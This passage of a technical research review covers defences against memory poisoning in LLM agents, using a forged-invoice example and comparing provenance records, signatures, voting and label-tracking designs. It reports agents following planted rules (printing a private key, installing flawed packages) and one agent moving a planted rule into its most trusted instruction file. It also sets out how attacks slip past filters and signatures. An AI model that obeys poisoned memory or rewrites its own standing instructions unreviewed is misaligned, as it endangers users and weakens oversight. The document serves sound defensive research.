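Some designs require more than the right format before a claim gains authority. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a claim at the authority of its least trusted source unless the platform records a specific event that raises it, tied to the same user, target, type of risk and scope. To gain authority, an account number from an invoice would need something like a manager's confirmation of that account for that supplier.

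*MemTX* (2026) also compares each new value with what is already in memory. A new value can replace an old one if its source has more authority, and the system rejects it if its source has less. If the two values come from different sources with equal authority, the system holds the new one for the user to review. RTW-A's rule assesses each candidate on its own, so it misses useful warning signs such as a sudden change to a supplier's bank account.

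### Why the model should not approve its own entries

Under RTW-A, the model can propose entries but cannot promote them. *Beyond Memory* (2026) similarly checks each proposal against the permissions that existed before it, so a proposal can't provide the authority it needs.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied agents that manage their own memory files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer. Some files loaded automatically at the start of a session, while the agent opened others only if it decided to. The researchers planted one harmful rule in a file, then gave the agent ordinary tasks over three sessions. They tested Claude Code with two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with two GPT models, running each combination ten times.

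| Planted rule | Result | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that prints the user's private key | Followed in first session | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| | Still in memory at the end | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Install a package version with known security flaws | Followed in first session | 80% | 70% | 0% | 80% |
| | Still in memory at the end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
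| Recommend a particular credit card | Followed in first session | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| | Still in memory at the end | 60% | 90% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it did not recognise the rule as harmful. In one example, it moved the planted rule from a preferences file, which the agent opens only when it seems relevant, to AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. AGENTS.md loads at the start of every session. GPT-5.2 then told the user to install the package. If RTW-A had sealed AGENTS.md, the runtime would have blocked the change.

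Gadgil and colleagues present this as a case study and do not report how often it happened. Their workspace's standing instructions also encouraged such edits by telling the agent to save anything useful and never to ask permission for routine updates. Still, many users would want an assistant that maintains its notes without constant questions.

A more capable model would not necessarily make safe promotion decisions. Opus 4.7 never printed the private key, but it left the rule about the key in the file every time, where a weaker model might follow it later. It also installed the flawed package in most first sessions. The GPT models usually deleted the rule, and in the published examples they wrote a security rule to replace it. This helped, but it also meant they rewrote their own standing instructions without review. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for changes to files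 with this much influence.

In preliminary tests, however, the researchers could not reliably get agents to overwrite their own trusted files by showing them outside content, so the main experiment started with the rule already in place. The most trusted files may therefore be harder to poison than ordinary notes, which agents in other studies often filled with planted text.

### Preferences and lessons that fit no field

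Zha and Wang accept that typed promotion may make memory less expressive. This may matter little for simple facts. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), two models answered questions about 48 histories, using records that they or the other model had written. They answered about 85 to 99 percent of the questions correctly with a fixed schema, and 34 to 48 percent with free-form notes. However, the comparison favours the schema, because the researchers built it from the synthetic task's own fields and used a different method to read each format.

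Lessons from experience are much harder to type. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes an agent that writes down strategies after completing tasks. Its score rose from 46.5 to 49.7 when it learned from failures as well as successes. One type of strategy was to check an answer against the task's requirements. RTW-A would reject such a strategy as a free-form instruction for the future.

The attacker's remark about approval and a useful lesson both tell the agent how to handle later tasks, so a schema that excludes all such instructions also excludes useful lessons. A developer can add fields for predictable preferences, such as the currency for a report, but an agent often learns things that nobody planned for.

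The loss also depends on whether the lessons helped the agent. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) counts a collection of lessons as helpful only if the agent succeeds more often with it than with no lessons. Zha and Wang did not make this comparison, so nobody knows how much usefulness the agent would lose under their schema.

One compromise is to put free text inside a typed entry. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) uses entries with a content field alongside required fields for type, provenance and the reason for saving. If the provenance is insufficient, the system marks the entry for review. This design can keep lessons, but the content field can also hold an attacker's instruction. The benchmark does not show how serious that risk is, because none of the conditions it compared produced harmful memories.

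Cerruti and colleagues tried a similar compromise, adding a free-text notes field to their typed records. Unauthorised actions fell from 27.7 to 14.7 percent on average, but rose from 10.5 to 14.0 percent in the cybersecurity tasks. The notes may have let the model record doubts and exceptions that the typed fields could not express. The experiment had no attacker, so it did not test whether the notes field could allow the kind of harm that typed memory is meant to prevent.

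Human review could admit some lessons to trusted memory without opening it to all free text. In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a project's findings enter an organisation's shared knowledge only through promotion, which involves rewriting each finding to make sense on its own. Nothing reaches the shared store until the project closes, and people have to work through a queue of candidates. A small accounts office could probably review a few lessons a month this way, but not every note its assistant writes.

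## What a provenance record says about an entry

The source check in typed promotion needs a reliable provenance record for each entry. That record covers several properties that are easy to confuse. For example, a developer may treat a valid signature as evidence that a bank account number is correct.

### Five properties of an entry

- Origin is the channel on which information reached the agent, such as a user's message, a trusted tool or an outside document. If a clerk pastes a paragraph of the invoice into the chat, its origin is the user, even though a stranger composed it.
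- Authorship is who wrote the entry. The assistant wrote the note about the supplier's new account, although the information came from outside.
- Integrity means that nobody has changed the entry since its author saved it. An administrator who corrects a mistyped digit directly in the database breaks the entry's integrity but makes it true.
- Lineage is the set of sources and earlier entries that an entry draws on. If the assistant later summarises its supplier notes, the summary comes from the agent's own memory, but its lineage leads back to the invoice.
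- Truth is whether the entry matches the facts. The attacker's account number stays false however carefully the runtime records the other four properties.

In the formal model in *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), an entry can be in the agent's accepted memory, come from an authenticated source and satisfy every rule about evidence, and still be false. An entry that lacks support can also be true.

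Their model also limits what a document can establish. An authenticated message from a third party can support a report of what that party claimed, but never a direct observation. The assistant could therefore record that an invoice listed a new account number, but not that the supplier has a new account. This wording doesn't stop a payment by itself, but it shows that nobody has confirmed the number.

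Lineage matters most when several entries agree. Suppose the assistant saves the account number, repeats it in a weekly summary and repeats it again in a payment plan. Three entries now give the same number, but they all depend on one invoice. He and Yu count two entries u and v as independent only if

Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Roots(u) is the set of accepted original sources at the start of u's lineage. The three entries share a root, so they count as one source. But an attacker can still count as two sources by sending two invoices from two addresses, because each invoice creates a separate root.

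He and Yu tested their own rules, without a language model, on 24 hand-written cases. Nineteen of the cases contained a statement the agent should not make without qualification. Code that used the fuller record let none of the 19 through, while code that checked only a source tag let 18 through. The result shows that a source tag leaves out necessary information, but not how well a deployed agent would perform.

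### The fields and who sets them

Proposals for provenance records overlap considerably. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, recommend storing the source type, the time, the authoring agent, the supporting evidence, the transformation applied, a confidence value and the update history. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an entry that an investigator could trace back to the user's request, the planning step, the tool call and the permission for the write. In that sketch, the platform's memory service, not the model, signs the entry.

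The table combines these ideas into one record and fills it in for the false account number.

| Field | Who sets it | Value in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The model proposes it and the runtime checks its format | The supplier's register number and the attacker's account number |
| Kind of claim | The runtime, from the origin | Reported by an outside document |
| Origin | The runtime, from the channel | External source (email attachment) |
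| Author | The runtime, from the program that asked to save | Accounts assistant |
| Lineage | The runtime, from its own list of what the prompt contained | This invoice file |
| Time and session | The runtime | The day the clerk filed the invoice |
| Scope | The developer's policy | Payments to this supplier |
| Expiry | The developer's policy | One year |
| Version | The memory store | Version 2 (version 1 holds the old account) |
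| Confirmation | The runtime, after an authorised person confirms on a separate screen | None |
| Integrity tag | A signing service outside the model's reach | Valid |

The entry is false, even though it is authentic, unaltered and correctly labelled. Its origin and empty confirmation field are the best warnings, but they help only if the runtime checks them before making a payment.

The model sets only the content. The table leaves out the confidence value because the model would have to supply it, and a competent forgery would probably receive a high one.

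Lineage is also useful for entries that were right when the agent wrote them but have since become outdated. A supplier may close an account, for example, while the old entry stays the same. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that record the reasons for each conclusion and consult them later. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37 percent fewer verification calls. These results held only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons.

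### Why the origin has to come from the channel

The runtime fetches the email or receives the user's message, so it can record which channel delivered the text. The text is not a reliable source for this information, because an attacker can write anything in it, including that the finance manager has confirmed the new account.

The model's own description of where an entry came from is not much more reliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, even when a label gives a different source. A model may therefore treat an invoice as a user's request if the invoice is written like one. Wang and colleagues also rank an agent's own statements about its sources as the weakest kind of provenance, below links that the runtime records as they happen.

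Xu and colleagues built 726 memory cases from recorded agent runs and used them to test a defence that guessed each entry's origin from its wording. A strict version stopped every attack but blocked every legitimate action. A lenient version allowed 97.9 percent of the legitimate actions and 98.4 percent of the attacks. Their own system, which reads labels that the platform sets according to the channel each entry came through, allowed 99 percent of the legitimate actions and none of the attacks.

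That zero success rate depends on correct labels. When Xu and colleagues forged 10 percent of the confirmations, 8.8 percent of the attacks succeeded. Missing labels were safer because the system treats unlabelled entries as untrusted. With 20 percent of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4 percent.

A trustworthy tool, such as the company's mail program, can return text written by a stranger. Xu and colleagues give a tool's output the lowest trust level among the tool and all the data it read. An invoice that the assistant fetches through the company's own archive tool therefore still counts as external.

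### Why the runtime has to record provenance at storage time

Suppose the assistants at two companies hold identical notes containing a new account number. A finance manager typed in the number at one company, while at the other it came from a forged invoice. A program that reads only the note can't determine which company is under attack. Each runtime had access to the number's origin when it saved the note, but lost that information if it didn't save it too.

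*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers cannot secure memory by adding protections only at retrieval or when the agent acts. To prove that it has fully deleted a poisoned entry, a system must be able to restore an earlier state of its memory. That requires provenance, which in turn requires a check on who may write. Without that check, a provenance record may exist, but its starting point is unverified. The survey also finds that complete provenance is rare in published designs.

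The survey offers only an argument for this, but an experiment by Xu and colleagues supports it. They had a model condense outside material into notes, then applied a filter that looked for signs of the source. The attack success rate was identical with and without the filter in all four tests, at 86.7 percent in one of them.

In *SMSR* (June 2026), Tarun Sharma tries to prove a related theorem, that no filter that judges entries by content alone can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. The proof relies on the attacker always being able to find a fluent, relevant and false statement that gets past the filter. The theorem is too broad as stated, because a filter that rejects every entry would stop every attack. But the argument does work against filters that look for odd wording or irrelevant content. In Sharma's test, false entries written like ordinary company policy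 got past such a filter and succeeded in all 15 scenarios.

If a developer adds provenance to an existing store and signs the old entries, the signatures prove only that nobody has changed those entries since they were signed, not where they came from. Unless other logs show where an old entry came from, the developer should record its origin as "unknown".

### What a keyed hash or a signature proves

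A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different value. A plain hash doesn't protect a memory entry, because an attacker who edits the entry can compute a new hash for it. A keyed hash, or HMAC, prevents this by mixing in a secret key. In Sharma's system, a signing service on the server computes a tag for each entry as the agent saves it:

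tag = HMAC_K(content ∥ session ID ∥ time)

K is the secret key, and ∥ means concatenation. At retrieval, the runtime recomputes the tag and ignores any entry whose tag doesn't match. An attacker without the key has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of guessing a valid tag. A match therefore shows that someone with access to the signing service submitted exactly this content, in this session, at this time.

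An HMAC uses the same key to make tags and to check them, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so an auditor can check entries without being able to forge them. If each writer has its own private key, as in *MemLineage*, the signature also shows which writer signed the entry.

Both methods stop an attacker who inserts or edits entries directly, for example through a badly configured database. They might also have exposed the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code. But that attack used an installed package, which normally runs with the user's permissions, so the package could have read a key stored in the user's files and signed its own entries. Sharma recommends keeping the key in a secrets manager or dedicated hardware.

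A tag protects only the fields used to compute it. Sharma's formula has no origin label, so a developer who adds one must include it in the calculation. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the database could change "external source" to "user" and the tag would still match. Tags on single entries don't show whether someone has deleted an entry or restored an old one with its original tag, such as an entry listing an account that the supplier has since closed. Detecting those changes requires a protected history of the whole store.

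None of this stops the invoice attack, because the attacker never touches the database. The assistant reads the invoice and asks to save the account number, and the signing service tags the entry because the request came from the assistant. The tag correctly shows that the assistant saved the entry and that nobody has altered it. When Sharma gave false entries valid tags, the attacks succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of scenarios, whether or not the runtime checked the tags.

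### Outvoting a false entry that has a valid tag

The second component of SMSR limits the influence of such entries without trying to identify them. For each question, the runtime retrieves 20 candidate entries with valid tags. It then has the model answer the question five times, each time from a new random selection of five of those entries. A second model, the judge, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the runtime returns an answer with the most common label.

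If one of the 20 candidates is false, it has a 5 in 20 chance of being in any one selection. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which the model believes the false entry whenever it appears. To win a majority, the entry then has to appear in at least three of the five selections, and the probability of that is

δ = Σ (i = 3 to 5) C(5, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(5 − i) ≈ 0.104

C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i selections out of five. The result is the system's certificate, which guarantees that the attack succeeds at most 10.4 percent of the time. For t false entries among m candidates, with k entries in each selection, the general formula replaces 0.75 with C(m − t, k) / C(m, k), the chance that a selection has no false entry, and 0.25 with one minus that chance.

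| False entries | Candidates | Certified maximum | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4% | not tested |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Each measured rate comes from 450 trials, with 15 questions about a fictional company's policies repeated 30 times each. The protection weakens quickly as false entries increase, and an attacker who can send one invoice can probably send three. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicate entries.

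Another of Sharma's tests is closer to the invoice example. The attacker only interacted with the agent, which wrote the false entry itself and had it signed. The entry was among the candidates in all 150 trials. The attack succeeded 65.3 percent of the time without a defence and 5.3 percent with both components. The improvement must have come from the voting, since the false entries had valid tags.

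With differently worded false entries in the small store, the measured rates were 43.1, 83.1 and 96.2 percent, slightly above the certified maximum but within the margin of error. The certificate's proof may also have a small gap. It assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes, but the published algorithm picks the most common of three labels, so a malicious answer with only two votes might win a two-two-one tie.

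The judge is a bigger difficulty, because each test scenario specified both the correct answer and the attacker's answer in advance. An accounts assistant has no such list, and if its judge could recognise a false account number, it would not need a vote. A judge that only grouped matching answers would be more realistic.

Even then, random selection treats true and false entries alike. If only one of 20 candidates contains the supplier's real account number, that number also has a 10.4 percent chance of appearing in at least three of the five selections. Voting suits facts that many entries repeat, but a typed store would normally hold a supplier's account number only once. Sharma reports that accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90 to 85 percent, but that test used a store of ten entries, where each entry had a 50 percent chance of being in any given selection. The method also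 needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

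## Keeping the origin label when the model rewrites an entry

When the accounts assistant condenses its notes into a weekly summary, it copies the new account number from the entry based on the forged invoice. Everything in the prompt comes from the assistant's own memory, so a runtime that looks only at where the prompt's contents were stored changes the number's label from "external source" to "agent".

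This is an example of laundering, which makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source. The summary's signature is valid, as the original note's was. Ordinary tidying can cause this without any action by the attacker.

### How often a rewrite loses the source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured this problem during consolidation, the step in which a model turns a conversation into compact memory entries. They call it authority collapse when consolidation keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on using it. The claim may well be true. For example, a calendar tool can correctly report that a time slot is free, but that doesn't mean the user has decided to book it.

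Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, starts from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telephone companies. The researchers wrote seven pairs of variants for each conversation, 350 in total. Both variants contain the same claim, such as the user's home city, but in one the user states it, while in the other it comes only from a tool result or the assistant and the user never confirms it. A later task depends on the claim, and the agent should complete it only if the user stated the claim.

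Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory software. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model saved some unconfirmed claims without their source. In the other combination, it saved no unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0 percent of these claims, saved 8.2 percent with the source and saved 17.8 percent without it. They thus dropped the source from about two-thirds of the unconfirmed claims they saved.

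Two of the seven kinds of claim resemble those in the invoice. Procedures from an outside source, like the remark about approval, became standing rules in 34.2 percent of cases. Unconfirmed operational details, like the account number, became plain facts in 16.6 percent of cases.

Better instructions reduce the problem. When the researchers told the models to save the claim, 55.8 percent of the unconfirmed claims lost their source. Adding an instruction to record who said what cut this to 9.9 percent, though the rate varied by model, from 0.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

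A poisoned memory can also look harmless in a test. Xu and colleagues had a small model condense material based on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The resulting notes led to the attacker's action in only 8.3 percent of cases. But 99.0 percent of the notes presented outside content as the user's history or an established procedure, and they might still lead to the attacker's action with a different model or in a later task.

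Naming the source in the text of a note is not a reliable solution. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how the memory product Mem0 turned a report that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into a statement that Alice has administrator clearance. An agent that controlled access then acted on that statement. In tests of different wordings, confident statements led to unauthorised access whether or not they named a source, while hedged statements mostly did not. Even if the label is kept in a separate record, the runtime needs a rule for labelling what the model writes next.

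### Marking everything the model writes

The simplest rule gives a new entry the restrictions of everything in the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the movement of labels through a language model as an open problem, and concludes that developers can currently assume only this combined label. RTW-A, the design with typed promotion, applies the same rule to taint. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, states the rule for a model's output as

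label(output) = label(context) ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The inputs are x₁ to xₙ, and ⊔ combines labels so that the result keeps every restriction. The context term covers influence on whether the step runs. For example, an invoice could prompt the assistant to write a note without supplying any of the note's words.

This rule cannot miss a source as long as the runtime has a complete list of inputs. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a defence that limits how much influence an entry from a low-trust source can have. Attacks that sent false content through a trusted tool succeeded 100 percent of the time when the content took on the tool's higher trust level, and never when it kept its original low level. The second result assumes that labels follow the content correctly, which the paper leaves to future work. The defence also gives too little weight to true corrections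 from low-trust sources, such as a supplier's genuine email about a change of bank.

The main drawback is that the marks spread. Suppose one entry in ten is marked because it came from outside, and each new note draws on five entries picked at random. The chance that a new note draws on at least one marked entry is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the assistant then writes a second set of notes from the first in the same way, 93 percent of the second set will be marked. Real retrieval isn't random, so notes on unrelated subjects may stay unmarked for longer. But a supplier's file comes mostly from invoices and emails, so almost every summary of it would soon count as untrusted.

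### Estimating which sources influenced a note

A finer approach marks a new entry only if an untrusted source influenced it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) studied prompts from open-source programs that insert values, such as a document or a user's question, into a template, and found that 12 to 14 percent of the inserted values had no visible effect on the output. Marking everything is therefore only slightly too strict for a single call, and most of the harm comes from repetition. The share of unused inputs is probably higher in an agent's memory, where a search may return many irrelevant entries.

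Researchers have several ways to estimate influence, and each can miss a source:

- Removal deletes an input and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. This works poorly if the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt. An attacker can exploit that by repeating the account number.
- Sensitivity methods calculate how much a small change to an input would affect the output. In an example from *GIF* (2026), such a method correctly found that an address had no influence, while a simple attention measure gave it 9 percent. But sensitivity falls almost to zero when the model is nearly certain of its output, even if the input determined that output.
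- Attention methods measure how strongly the model reads each input while it writes. A model can read something without using it, so these methods may mark too much. They also miss sources if the developer sets the cut-off too high.

The *Sightline* experiments show how large these errors can be. They measured how often a method ranks an input that the model used above one it didn't, where guessing gives 50 percent. On four small open models, removal scored 93 to 97 percent when a value appeared once, but only 54 to 69 percent after the researchers added two copies. GIF scored 63 to 75 percent on the outputs the models were most confident about.

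Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that a model used a piece of text. In one test, the researchers put a unique value, such as a name or number, into each prompt and looked for exact copies in the output. This resembles a model copying an account number into a note. Sightline detected all 476 copied values, while two other attention methods found between 34 and 77 percent, depending on the model.

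A developer can also set Sightline's threshold so that it misses a chosen share of real influences. With that share at about 1 percent, Sightline removed 44 to 66 percent of the unnecessary marks. The miss rate is an average over calls like those in the calibration data, so it could be higher against someone who searches for inputs that Sightline misses. Errors also accumulate over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 1 percent chance of losing a label, about 5 percent of labels are lost after five rewrites.

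*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and others that does not rely entirely on the estimate. It identifies the influential messages, then has the model rewrite its response from those messages alone. If the method wrongly leaves out the invoice, the account number should disappear from the new response, unless another message also contains it. The mistake then removes information instead of producing a false label. The method needs a second response from the model, and untrusted text might still affect which messages it selects.

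### How MemLineage passes a label on

*MemLineage*, by Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou, can use either approach. Besides the usual provenance fields, each entry has hashes of the original source and of the prompt. It also lists its parents, the earlier entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it, with a weight for each. The last part of the label is a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external.

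The writer signs all these fields, including the trust level. MemLineage also adds each entry to an append-only log, where a deletion adds a new record and leaves the old one in place. This protects the history of entries, which signing each entry separately does not.

The parent lists form a graph. In the invoice example, one link runs from the invoice to the assistant's first note and another from that note to the weekly summary. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The runtime ignores links at or below a threshold τ and gives the new entry c the least safe trust level among its remaining parents p:

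trust(c) = max over p of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.3, the invoice has trust level 3 and its link to the first note has weight 0.9. The note then also gets level 3. If the link from the note to the summary has weight 0.6, the summary gets level 3 as well, even if all its other parents are trusted. By applying the rule one link at a time, Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link along the path stays above the threshold.

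If no link exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this the conservative choice because it avoids assuming an untrusted source without evidence. For payments it is the riskier choice, since the account number stays fully trusted if MemLineage misses an untrusted source. A developer can reverse the default, but this causes more false alarms.

MemLineage offers three ways to set the weights:

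- The coarse method gives weight 1 to every parent in the retrieved entries or tool output, and 0 to everything else. This amounts to marking everything, although the runtime still tracks each entry separately.
- The judge method asks a second model to score each parent's influence. The judge has to read the attacker's text, so MemLineage passes that text as quoted data, limits its length and tells the judge not to follow instructions in it.
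- The attention method adds up the attention that the model paid to each parent. It requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

The *Sightline* results suggest that a small model would make a poor judge. When asked whether an output had used a given input, Qwen3-8B answered yes more than 98 percent of the time. With such a judge, the runtime would make an extra model call and still mark nearly everything. Larger models did better, but one needed about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds per input.

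### Choosing a threshold for repeated rewrites

A threshold that works for one rewrite may fail after several. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that becomes less certain each time, so that the link created by rewrite number K has the weight

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1)

The weight is 0.9 for K = 1 and 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, for K = 5. The last link always has the lowest weight, so the untrusted label reaches the final note only if that weight exceeds the threshold.

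| Number of rewrites | Weight of last link | Label survives at τ = 0.10 | Label survives at τ = 0.30 | Label survives at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

Raising the threshold weakens the defence because the runtime ignores more links. For agents that may rewrite a note five times, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. Their formula allows anything below about 0.216, so 0.20 would also work, but they tested no values between 0.10 and 0.30.

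They also state that a test with one rewrite would suggest a ceiling of 0.30. But in their own results the label survives one rewrite at 0.50, and the formula would allow any threshold below 0.9. The general warning still holds, since a developer who tested only one rewrite could choose a threshold far too high for five rewrites.

The rate of decay is assumed, not measured from a real judge. If a judge compares consecutive notes and each repeats the same account number, there is no obvious reason for the weight to fall. It might fall if the number becomes a small detail in an increasingly long summary, but a low weight would then be misleading, because the attacker needs only that detail.

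### MemLineage's tests

The main test used no live language model. A script determined what the attacker planted, what the agent wrote and which action followed. It covered three families of attack:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants an entry that a later query triggers | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A harmful entry enters memory under the agent's own signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
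| The agent rewrites outside content as its own note | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The script and the rules fixed each outcome in advance, so these results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would stop a real attack. MemLineage also used the coarse method here, so the results support marking everything in the prompt. Ouyang and Hou tested the judge method only with preset weights and didn't test the attention method.

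A smaller test with live models is closer to the invoice example. In one session, a model summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In a later session, the agent retrieved only the summary and could take a sensitive action. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. GPT-5.2 never did. With MemLineage, no sensitive action went through, but the samples are too small to estimate its failure rate.

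Ouyang and Hou also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on six pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a banking task with an attack. Under the default setting, the attack succeeded in only one of the six pairs without a defence, and in none with MemLineage. The researchers then made the agent vulnerable by having it treat records in tool output as trusted instructions. With this change, the attack succeeded in all six pairs both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage.

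The six-to-zero result shows that the final check on payments can stop a compromised model. It is only weak evidence that labels survive rewriting, because AgentDojo has no persistent memory and the researchers supplied the source labels themselves.

### Predicting a source for each note

Zhan and colleagues compared finer labels with marking everything, in a setting where the agent also had legitimate work to do. They first gave seven models the saved claim directly and varied how they presented the source and label. An action is unauthorised here if the agent based it on a claim the user never confirmed.

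| What the acting model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with the strictest label, whatever its source | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Claim with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in the wording and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

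Without the source, the models acted on confirmed and unconfirmed claims about equally often. Marking everything stopped most unauthorised actions, but it stopped the authorised ones too. Correct labels let the models tell confirmed claims from unconfirmed ones. However, the labels were only text in the prompt, so a model could ignore them. GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33.1 percent of correctly labelled unconfirmed claims, while none of the other six models exceeded 1.7 percent.

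The researchers then tested a complete system that had to determine the labels itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. Qwen3.7-Max read the original conversation and picked the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code set the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Qwen3.7-Max therefore had to find the right message but didn't have to judge how trustworthy its source was.

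Without labels, the agent took 59 unauthorised actions in 350 cases and completed 139 of 350 authorised tasks. With predicted labels, it took no unauthorised actions and completed 140 tasks. Giving every memory the strictest label also prevented all unauthorised actions, but the agent completed no tasks. Of the 4,453 predicted labels, 26 gave a memory too much authority, and none of those errors led to an unauthorised action.

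This is the best evidence here that a runtime can keep useful distinctions after a rewrite. But the cases came from only 50 base conversations, and the researchers' 95 percent interval for the rate of unauthorised actions reaches 7.1 percent. The unconfirmed claims were also plain statements, not text written to mislead the model that picks the source. An attacker might be able to word an invoice so that this model attributes the account number to the clerk.

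The assistant's weekly summary is also hard to label because it draws on several notes. It may combine a payment date from the clerk with an account number from the forged invoice, so no single source label fits the whole entry. Zhan and colleagues tested one rewrite of a conversation, and their system chose a single source for each memory. Typed fields make mixed entries easier to handle because the runtime can record separate sources for the date and the account number.

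## Using provenance to permit or refuse an action

Labels protect an agent only if something acts on them, and Zhan and colleagues' tests showed that a model may ignore labels in its prompt. An action gate avoids this problem because ordinary code, not the model, reads the labels and permits or refuses each action. Microsoft notes that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can trigger any action the agent can take at a user's request, which is a good reason to build a gate.

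Most published action gates cover a single run, in which an agent receives a request, works on it and stops. They need additions before they can protect memory.

### Planning a payment without reading the invoice

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model that Jacob and colleagues later adapted for typed fields. In the original pattern, an ordinary software controller stores results as variables and gives the privileged model only their names.

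To pay an invoice, the privileged model might tell the controller to fetch the document as VAR1, have the quarantined model extract the account number from it as VAR2, and send the payment to VAR2. The privileged model never reads the remark about approval and so can't follow it. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when that output is a choice from a fixed set of categories and code has checked it.

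He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also get around the separation by persuading the user to paste hostile text into the chat.

The pattern has another weakness, which matters more for the invoice. The quarantined model still takes the account number from the attacker's document, so the money goes to the wrong account even though the privileged model's plan is correct.

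### CaMeL: following a value through a program

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, that give a value's source and who may read it. Before calling a tool, the interpreter checks these tags against that tool's policy.

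The accounts assistant's program might have three lines:

1. Fetch the supplier's invoice. The interpreter tags it as external.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the account number. The interpreter records that the number came from the invoice.
3. Pay that account. The policy for payments requires an account number from the company's supplier register, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

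Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an early version of CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky, and suggest applying strict checks only to actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as bank transfers.

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approval requests. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL assumes the user's request is honest and doesn't block every indirect leak. For example, if a program visits a website as many times as some secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

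The interpreter can also miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets approval to "not needed" and changes it to "needed" only if the invoice mentions a new account. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the variable keeps its first value and may keep its trusted label, even though the invoice determined the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap, which other researchers found, and its own extension of CaMeL inherits it.

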